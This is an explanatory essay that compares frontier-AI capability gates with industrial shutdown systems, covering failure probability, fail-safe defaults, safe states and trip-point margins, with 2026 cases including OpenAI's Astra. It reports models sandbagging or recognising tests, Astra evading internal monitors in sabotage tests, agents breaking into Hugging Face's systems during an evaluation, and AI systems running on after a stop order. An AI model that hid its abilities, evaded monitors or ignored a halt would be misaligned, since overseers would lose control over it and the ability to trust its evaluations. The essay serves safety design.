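# Capability threshold gates for frontier AI that stay safe when the evaluations fail

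## What a capability gate is, and what plant safety systems can teach about it

A capability threshold gate is the procedure a developer of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) uses to decide whether a new model may go on to further training, internal use or release. The developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability such as real help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. A model that reaches the threshold has to wait, or goes ahead only under restrictions or with stronger safeguards. The gate consists of the evaluations, the rule for interpreting them and the action that follows.

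Anthropic put the first version of its policy into effect in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists eight companies with written conditions for halting development. Only seven deal with elicitation, the work of drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Without elicitation, a test may measure little more than the tester's lack of effort. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

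All of these gates depend on tests, and tests can be wrong. Chemical plants have faced a similar problem for decades. Their automatic shutdown systems, called safety instrumented systems (SIS), rely on instruments that may be broken when the plant needs them. Process engineers have learned to design for such failures, find broken instruments in time, and estimate the remaining risk. Much of this applies to AI.

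### One gate at work

In August 2026 OpenAI's gate acted on a model called Astra. Under the company's policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached only High, the level below.

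OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August, describes the sequence of events. Internal evaluations over a few days showed a large advance, experts added their assessments, and on the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet a stricter set of security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity.

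After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Doubt about whether Astra was dangerous was enough to trip OpenAI's gate, and proof that it was came more than three weeks later. The trip led to a partial hold, then to added safeguards, then to release. This sequence doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough, because a gate can work perfectly and a dangerous model can still be released with weak protections.

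### The three main frameworks

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July. It names four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- the ability to stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a novel weapon of that kind would require
- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later
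- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research and development, above all in AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. It also makes a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The first version of the policy contained a firmer pledge to pause, which the February 2026 rewrite loosened. The company gathers its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens next. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than fixing the deciding tests in advance, and concedes that people will disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

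Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. A newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how the company's practices fit the law in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra's results, and put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

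Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning evaluations, continues with a fuller analysis of the model's capabilities and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The company applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 also added another category, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains.

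OpenAI's framework is the most like a switch of the three, because each capability level triggers a specific duty. Anthropic's depends more on the company continuing to make a convincing argument about risk. In each case, the developer judges its own model.

### A tank, a switch and a valve

When a tank fills with petrol from a pipeline, operators watch the level on a gauge and normally stop the flow when the tank is, say, 80 per cent full. A separate safety system has its own float switch at 90 per cent, its own logic (a relay or a small dedicated computer) and its own shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. Engineers call these parts the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. When petrol lifts the float, the switch opens a circuit, the logic cuts the power to the valve, and a spring closes the valve, which puts the tank in its safe state by stopping it from filling.

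The system is idle nearly all the time. It needs to act only when the gauge sticks or an operator looks away, and the level keeps rising. An occasion when the system needs to act is called a demand.

If a wire in the switch circuit breaks, the logic loses its signal and shuts the valve, even if the tank is only half full. This is a safe failure, because the false trip delays a delivery but nothing spills. If the float jams on its rod or the valve seizes open, the failure is dangerous, because petrol will overflow the next time the level rises too far.

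The two kinds of fault also differ in how they are discovered. The broken wire is discovered within seconds, because the flow stops and somebody goes to find out why. With the jammed float, a working switch and a dead one look the same from the control room as long as the level stays low. The failure stays hidden until a demand exposes it or a technician finds it with a proof test, which means lifting the float on purpose and watching whether the valve closes.

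Hidden failures are the reason why engineers describe such a system by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when the plant needs it. A simple version of the arithmetic goes as follows. Let hidden dangerous faults strike the switch at a rate of λ per year, and let the technician test it every T years and repair whatever is broken. Just after a test the chance that the switch is dead is close to zero. Just before the next one it has climbed to about λT. A demand can arrive at any moment in between, so on average

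PFD ≈ λT / 2.

With one fault in fifty years (λ = 0.02) and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.01. If the plant tests the same switch only every five years, the PFD rises to 0.05. The formula assumes that λT is small and that the test finds every fault. If the test misses some kinds of fault, those faults build up from year to year.

All the parts have to work for petrol to stop flowing, so their PFDs roughly add. Made-up but plausible figures of 0.01 for the switch, 0.001 for the logic and 0.02 for the valve give a total of 0.031. If the ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 320 years.

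The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its companion for the process industries, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
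| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank's 0.031 falls in the SIL 1 range, but to qualify as SIL 1 the system must also meet requirements on how people design, build and maintain it.

### From the tank to the gate

The parts of a gate line up with those of the tank, and Astra supplies a real case for each.

| Part | Tank | Capability gate | Astra, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
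| Sensor | High-level switch | Evaluations | Internal cyber evaluations and expert assessments |
| Logic | Relay or small computer | Decision rule | "Cannot rule out" Critical counts as a trip |
| Final element | Shut-off valve | Hold, restriction or added safeguards | Non-compliant work paused, monitoring added |

The one large difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and may perform below its ability, whereas petrol behaves the same with or without a float in the tank. Researchers call recognising the test evaluation awareness, and underperforming on it sandbagging. Developers take this possibility seriously. In its scaling policy, Anthropic declines to give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger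 covert capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Multiplying the rate of demands by the PFD is therefore less reliable for a model than for the tank. A float is no more likely to jam on the day the petrol rises too far, but a gate may be more likely to fail when a model is over the threshold, because the abilities that put it there could also help it spot a test. The relevant figure is the chance of failure *given* a model above the threshold, and a long record of correct readings on harmless models is weak evidence of that.

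The logic differs too, though less fundamentally. A relay responds to a single signal without interpreting it, whereas a gate relies on people to weigh a body of evidence, which has become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

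Plants also have a manual shutdown button, which an operator may press without waiting for any instrument, and AI developers can likewise choose to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Such a pause may do a lot of good, but it should not count towards the gate's reliability, because nobody can work out the PFD of a decision that a person is free not to take.

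### A missed model and a broken test

The people who run a gate may learn that a model above the threshold has gone through without the required safeguards. This is a miss, a demand on which the gate failed. Or they may learn that an evaluation does not work, although nothing dangerous has gone through as far as anyone knows. In the plant, the first case is like finding spilled petrol, and the second is like a technician finding a jammed float when no petrol has spilled.

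In a 2024 review of its first year under its scaling policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N, in which the tester lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model reason step by step before it answers. Without these techniques, a test can score a model below its real ability. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. The fault was found in a compliance review rather than a deliberate proof test, but it is likewise evidence about the evaluations, and it gave no sign that a dangerous model had passed them.

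If a test in June finds the float jammed, and the last good test was in January, the plant should check whether the level rose too high in between. Likewise, if an evaluation is found to be broken, every model that has passed the gate since the evaluation last demonstrably worked should be tested again. Calling the discovery a near miss would overstate it, but treating it as routine maintenance would mean skipping these checks.

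A possible miss is harder to settle, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed in 2026. The company counts that threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities are advancing, or look set to advance, at twice their earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. (If a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a year at twice the pace multiplies it by 81.) In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to non-public data agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

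Several more answers followed within days. Cotra (2026), who was outside the project, judged from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 9 November, in the safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model was below the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected rather than those it had observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

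So it is still unclear whether the July models were a miss. They were if they were above the line and the company treated them as below it, even though METR saw little danger in them. This doubt has no close parallel in the plant, where an overflow shows that the jammed float failed to stop the rising level. A capability gate can fail when needed without leaving visible evidence, so a developer's recorded misses are a lower bound on the actual number.

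### An invented developer

How reliable a gate has to be depends partly on how often it has to work. A hypothetical developer brings six major models a year to its gate. Two are above a capability threshold whose safeguards are not yet in place, and four are below it. The developer does not know in advance which are which.

Its gate therefore faces two demands a year. At a PFD of 0.1, the weak end of SIL 1, the gate misses one dangerous model every five years on average. If the demands are independent, the chance of at least one miss in five years, or ten demands, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent. At a PFD of 0.01, the average gap between misses is fifty years and the five-year chance is about 10 per cent. A gate that catches only half of the dangerous models misses one a year on average.

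Two demands a year exceeds the limit in IEC 61508, which applies the PFD to functions that face no more than one demand a year and grades those with more frequent demands by dangerous failures per hour. An hourly rate would mean little for a gate used on six models a year, so the chance of failure per demand is still the sensible measure. But the invented developer's gate faces demands about twenty times as often as the petrol tank's switch, so at an equal PFD it will fail about twenty times as often.

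The developer could also reduce the number of demands by having safeguards ready before the models arrive. Anthropic does something close to this at its lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It maintains a standing set of protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model, and commits to maintaining or improving them. Safeguards are then already in place when the next model crosses that threshold, so a wrong reading at the gate matters much less. In the invented case those safeguards are still missing, so safety depends entirely on the gate catching the two models in six that cross the threshold, and the gate could trip falsely on any of the other four.

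## Choosing the safe state and the default when evidence is missing

A broken wire shuts the valve on the petrol tank only because an engineer chose to wire it that way. While the level is normal, the float switch stays closed and carries a current that holds the valve open against its spring. Instrumentation Tools, a website for control engineers, describes a similar loop with a pressure switch, where a steady current indicates that the plant is healthy. If the current stops for any reason, the valve closes. Engineers call this de-energise to trip. According to Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, loss of power, a damaged cable, a failed controller and an interrupted signal all move such a system to its safe state.

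The reverse arrangement, energise to trip, leaves the circuit unpowered in normal operation and sends power to the valve when it has to close. A broken wire can then go unnoticed until the valve fails to close. Some plants accept this because a blown fuse no longer stops production. Foord and Howard, in *Energise to trip?*, describe the choice as a trade-off between safety and availability, and note that the published guidance on it is only a paragraph or two long.

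An AI developer can end up with energise to trip without choosing it. Suppose a launch goes ahead on the planned date unless the evaluators report a dangerous result. If an evaluation crashes or the evaluators run out of time, nobody reports anything and the developer releases the model, just as it would after a good result.

### The default rule

We can reverse the gate's default by treating a model as above the capability threshold until valid evidence shows that it is below. The table applies this rule to the four things that decision makers can receive. "Passed" means that the model showed too little ability to be dangerous.

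| Input | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | A sound test finds the model well below the threshold | Lets the model proceed under its present safeguards until the result expires |
| Test failed | A sound test finds the dangerous ability | Trips |
| Test invalid | The model refused half the questions, or the scoring script crashed | Trips until a repaired test clears the model |
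| Test not run | The team ran out of time, or changed the model after testing it | Trips until a test clears the model |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in force from May 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite, required the company to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

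The policy also set requirements for valid evidence. Evaluators had to identify who might misuse the model and how, and check that a low score reflected a lack of ability rather than a flaw in the test. They had to test a version without safety training, because refusals can hide abilities. They also had to consider what the model could do with the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompts available to a realistic attacker. A low score without this work belongs in the third row of the table, not the first.

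A result from an invalid test can still be a warning. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Until the new results were in, the perfect score proved little about Astra's ability, but it would have been reckless to treat the model as having passed the safety gate.

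Even a valid pass goes out of date, because people find better ways to draw out the same model's abilities. Anthropic required a new full assessment after six calendar months of such improvements. It also required one when a model's performance in risky domains had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

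An old result expires at the calendar limit even if everybody forgets about it. But the fourfold trigger works only if somebody measures the increase and notices it, so that part of the gate is energise to trip. A developer can reduce this weakness by printing an expiry date on every result and naming the exact model version it covers.

The default rule deals with missing and visibly broken evidence, which is a large share of what can go wrong in a hurried release. It does not protect against convincing but wrong results, such as an apparently valid pass from a model that hid its ability on a well-run test, so the quality of the tests still matters.

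### What the gate should do when it trips

IEC 61511 requires designers to define a safe state for each safety function, meaning a stable state in which the plant has avoided the hazardous event or sufficiently reduced its effects. Ed Marszal, who heads the process safety consultancy Kenexis, thinks this is harder than it looks, because a shutdown often sets off dozens of actions and engineers are tempted to count them all as part of the safety function. He would count only the "minimum and sufficient" actions, the smallest set that prevents the particular accident. When a fired heater shuts down, for example, two valves close to cut off the fuel and a third opens to vent the pipe between them. Only the two closures prevent the explosion, so the reliability calculation should leave out the vent valve.

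For a capability gate there are six main candidates.

| Safe state | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold release | Misuse by the public | Theft of the model, misuse by staff, harmful actions by the model during internal use |
| Limit access | Misuse by people outside a vetted group | Misuse or carelessness inside the group, stolen accounts, theft of the model |
| Add safeguards | Many harmful requests and some harmful actions by the model | Ways round the safeguards, harms outside their scope, theft of the model |
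| Stop internal use | Harmful actions by the model and misuse through the company's own tools | Theft of the model, and any use outside the company |
| Pause training | Further growth in ability | Everything the existing version can already do, including in a thief's hands |
| Secure the weights | Theft by the attackers whom the controls can stop | Misuse through normal access, theft by stronger attackers |

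A paused model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can still be stolen, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors. Almost any other safe state therefore also requires securing the weights. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could move them to an isolated network used for nothing else while it built the full protections. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would delete the weights, which prevents theft unless someone already has a copy.

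The right combination depends on how the harm would happen. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger comes from users and thieves, so restricting what users can get from it and securing the weights may be enough. Anthropic's old policy let training continue in that case once the security standard was in place. A model that can break into hardened computer systems could also do damage while its developer is still testing it, so OpenAI plans for unauthorised actions by the model as well as for malicious users. Withholding release addresses only part of that danger. With automated AI research, most of the danger lies inside the company, so withholding public release does little to reduce it.

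Developers that publish their model weights have fewer options, because their gate has to work before publication. They can hold back a release, but once the weights are out they can't limit access, and anyone with the files may be able to train the safeguards away.

Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep running and depend on power and other supplies. Holding a release is passive because the model stays unreleased even if no one does anything. Monitoring is active, since it needs computing power, working software and people to answer the alarms. If it stops while the model keeps running, the system leaves the safe state without anyone deciding that it should. A developer can guard against this by making the model's access to tools depend on a live signal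 from the monitor. But a running monitor can still be fooled. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

An AI system may also keep running after it has been ordered to stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a successfully registered safety block does not confirm that the work has halted or that earlier actions have been undone. An industrial plant can fit a sensor to detect whether a valve has closed. The equivalent for an AI system is a check that the processes have ended, the credentials no longer work and no copies are running elsewhere.

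States that are safe one at a time can also be hazardous together, and IEC 61511 calls for designers to look for such combinations. Marszal gives the example of an oil facility that protects a separator by diverting oil to an emergency tank, which then overfills. At an AI company, stopping all work on a model also stops the experiments that could make it safer or show that the trip was false. When OpenAI held back work on Astra in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. A company that expects to hold models should have such an environment ready, because otherwise a hold will delay the work needed to lift it.

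### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

The same default can apply on a much shorter timescale, to a single run of a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

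This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since an unclear alert leads to a pause, but people still have to carry out the pause. If the teams miss the page or argue past the deadline, the run could continue. A true de-energise-to-trip version would stop the run automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody had cleared the alert.

The time limit also needs a justification. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone pauses it. Plant designers compare a safety system's response time with the time an accident takes to develop. An hour may be soon enough to pause a training run that is slowly going wrong, but far too late for an agent already inside someone else's network.

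In *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*, OpenAI advises ordinary users to leave a task stopped if they cannot determine whether it should continue.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could significantly help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without establishing that the model needed it.

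Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main findings that together meant the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though neither proved that it was. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

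The safe state was a release with added safeguards. Separate AI models called classifiers monitored Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limited the flow of data out of the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would take either a long time or a conspicuous amount of traffic.

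These measures had known gaps. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The security standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do.

If a developer can't show that a model is below level 3, it can't simply assume that the model is below level 4. Anthropic's policy required a follow-up assessment for this reason, and the company concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Without that assessment, a developer could put a model into a safe state designed for a less dangerous one.

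Tripping the gate caused little disruption because Anthropic had started early. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were necessary, so it could act while still uncertain and still launch. The default was also reversible, since Anthropic kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if later tests cleared the model.

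### Astra, and an earlier pause with a different cause

OpenAI stopped or slowed work in the summer of 2026 for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The earlier one was an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The later one was the finding that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The table separates the two, using OpenAI's notice of 18 August and its other statements. In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for good results.

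| Date | Response to the Hugging Face incident | Response to Astra's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| After the incident | Halts runs in research clusters that can execute code or reach the internet; pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | |
| 7 August | | Announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability; pauses Astra work that falls short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Still holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still holds a significant number of Astra workloads |
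| 28 August | Restarts the large run | |
| 1 September | Still holds some smaller experimental runs | Confirms Critical capability |
| 3 September | | Releases GPT-6 Astra |

The division isn't perfectly clean, because the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training and the large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. By then OpenAI was citing both developments as reasons for slowing down. But the pause followed an actual break-in, like a plant shutting down after a spill. Only the 7 August action shows the capability gate responding to an evaluation, so only that action counts as a trip.

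Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have stayed under weaker controls for another 25 days, even though it could already find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

Harder tests provided the confirmation. Astra exploited the 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several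 flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

In the August trip, OpenAI tightened its controls after an evaluation had raised doubts. A strict default would also put a new version under those controls before its first evaluation. By the September release, OpenAI had moved in that direction, and it now lists an alignment evaluation that must be complete before a model is used internally. This covers the fourth row of the default table for alignment evaluations, which test what a model tends to do, but not for capability evaluations, which test what it can do.

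At release, the safe state changed from a partial hold to safeguards and limited access. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the general public would get Astra, but only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent, the company also uses classifiers and monitors accounts.

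Anthropic set a precedent for limited access in April, when it restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as the first company to take that approach with a new model. For cyber capabilities, limited access has an advantage over a complete hold because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the companies are vetted and how good their security is.

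### When no model can be ruled out

The default rule can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones if the available tests can no longer clear any new model, because every model then trips the gate.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but good scores on those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It looked for better evidence and supported a large wet-lab trial, a study of practical laboratory work, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

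When the gate trips on every model, a trip no longer helps identify the dangerous ones. Suppose the invented developer, with two dangerous models among its six a year, has quick tests that never clear a dangerous model. In the first year, the tests clear three of the four harmless models, so the gate trips on the other three, and a tripped model has a two-in-three chance of being dangerous. Later, every model does well on the tests and the gate trips on all six. The chance is then two in six, the same as before any testing.

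The gate misses no dangerous model in either year, but its result no longer provides any information. The developer therefore has no reason to test, since the result will be the same whatever the tests find. Others also have less reason to listen. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Slow trials are better for confirming a trip than for lifting one. If the invented developer's trial takes six months and a new model arrives every two months, three newer models exist by the time the result comes in. A finding that the old model was dangerous still helps, because its more capable successors are probably dangerous too, but a finding that it was harmless clears only the old model.

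The rule treated models differently when evaluators could still use the tests to distinguish their capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because its gains were more modest and did not approach the threshold. The Astra case shows that new tests can sometimes restore the distinction within weeks. This is easier in cybersecurity than in biology because evaluators can quickly see whether an attack on a test computer works. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes people, equipment and months. The objection is therefore much more serious for biological thresholds than for cyber ones, at least while evaluators can keep finding harder targets.

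If a developer can't build better tests, it can make the safe state permanent, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 after judging the burden reasonable. The developer can then focus its testing on the next threshold up, where a result could still change its decision. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had anticipated a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

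Defaulting to the next set of safeguards works only if those safeguards exist. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which said its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". If a developer can't rule out a capability that calls for such protection, the default rule means an indefinite hold. Anthropic said it restructured its policy because of the ambiguity of its thresholds, the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements on its own.

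A plant that cannot reach its safe state should not be running. Anthropic does not apply the same rule to its models. It argues that shutting down a plant does not make neighbouring plants more dangerous, whereas a cautious AI developer that stops may leave the field to careless ones. Its current policy therefore commits it to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The argument about careless rivals is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

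GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about such constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Its judgment seems right for the higher levels, where the safeguards may not exist. But it is a poor reason to give up the default at levels where the safeguards do exist, since a company can apply the default there and still release its models, as happened with ASL-3.

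## Setting the trip point below the level that matters

The float switch on the petrol tank sits at 90 per cent because petrol keeps flowing in while the valve closes. The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calculates how far below the top the trip point should be for a tank 20 metres high that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The site allows two minutes between the trip and the end of the flow, including time to close a second valve if the first one fails. In that time, 40 cubic metres can flow in and raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the trip point is set at 19.92 metres. Another tank in the guidance has no automatic shut-off. Its owner timed emergency drills and allows ten minutes for staff to stop the flow, which requires a gap of 40 centimetres.

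The guidance calls the 8 centimetres a bare minimum, because the level can surge during filling and the contents can expand after the flow stops. The calculation also treats the float's reading as exact.

Nuclear engineers have a fuller method for setting trip points. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor protection to act early enough to correct a problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard, ISA-67.04.01, for calculating how early that is. According to ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), the industry first developed the standard in the 1970s, after plants reported many cases of instruments drifting past their permitted settings. Engineers start with an accident analysis that accounts for the time the plant takes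 to respond, and from it they get an analytical limit. That limit normally ignores instrument error, so they subtract the error to get the trip point.

An instrument set to trip at a fixed level will not trip at exactly that level every time. The NRC's 2014 draft of *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* treats the actual trip level as a random variable, which nobody can know exactly even during a calibration. The margin has to be wide enough to cover nearly all the levels at which the instrument might trip.

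### Four allowances

The same subtraction works for a capability gate:

trip point = limit − bias − random error − drift − growth during the response

| Allowance | In a plant | In a capability gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A gauge that always reads low | Elicitation shortfall: ability that the testers fail to draw out |
| Random error | Scatter in the readings | Variation between runs and between graders |
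| Drift | Movement of the instrument between calibrations | Growth in capability between tests |
| Response time | Petrol arriving while the valve closes | Growth in capability while the developer builds safeguards |

Drift is the least exact match, because in a capability gate the capability being measured changes, rather than the instrument as in a plant. In both cases, the last reading becomes less reliable with time.

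The size of the safety margin depends on how hard others might try to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. Google notes that outsiders may put far more effort into this than the company puts into testing, so its evaluations have to be conservative. For automated AI research, Google assumes that nobody will try much harder than it does, and it can also use its own record of how much its models speed up its research.

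The response allowance depends on what the gate does when it trips. If a trip stops all training and use at once, capability hardly grows while the developer builds safeguards. If training and internal use continue, the allowance has to cover the capability gained over the whole time the safeguards take to build.

### Why biases add and random errors partly cancel

A bias shifts every reading in the same direction. If weak prompting lowers the score by 3 points and missing tools lower it by another point, the test reads 4 points low every time, and repeating it doesn't reduce the error.

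Independent random errors sometimes push in opposite directions. A model may have an unlucky run on the same day that the grader is generous. For independent errors the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so two errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ combine to

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 points combine to √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 points, rather than the 3.5 that adding them would give.

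The formula fails if the errors share a cause. For example, if one AI grader marks two sets of tasks too harshly, both scores will be too low. The developer should then add the errors directly or measure how correlated they are. The ISA standard likewise allows engineers to add errors directly when they are dependent or not random.

There is a long-running argument about how to add up an instrument's drift over several periods. In the NRC's example, a transmitter's maker specifies a drift of 0.25 per cent every six months, but the plant calibrates it only every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four periods gives 1 per cent, while taking the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.5 per cent. The smaller figure is right only if the drift in each period is independent of the others and as likely to go up as down. Capability mostly goes up from one generation of frontier models to the next,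 so a developer should add the expected growth in full.

### The invented developer's trip point

The hypothetical developer scores its models on a capability index, and the scores rise by 14 points a year. It has decided that its capability threshold corresponds to a score of 200. A new model reaches the gate every two months. The developer would need four months to build the missing safeguards, and it plans to keep training while it builds them.

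In the worst case, a model scores just below the trip point and passes. The next test is two months away, and the safeguards arrive four months after that. By then, six months of capability growth have added 7 points.

| Allowance (all figures invented) | Points |
|---|---|
| Growth until the next test, two months | 2.3 |
| Growth while safeguards are built, four months | 4.7 |
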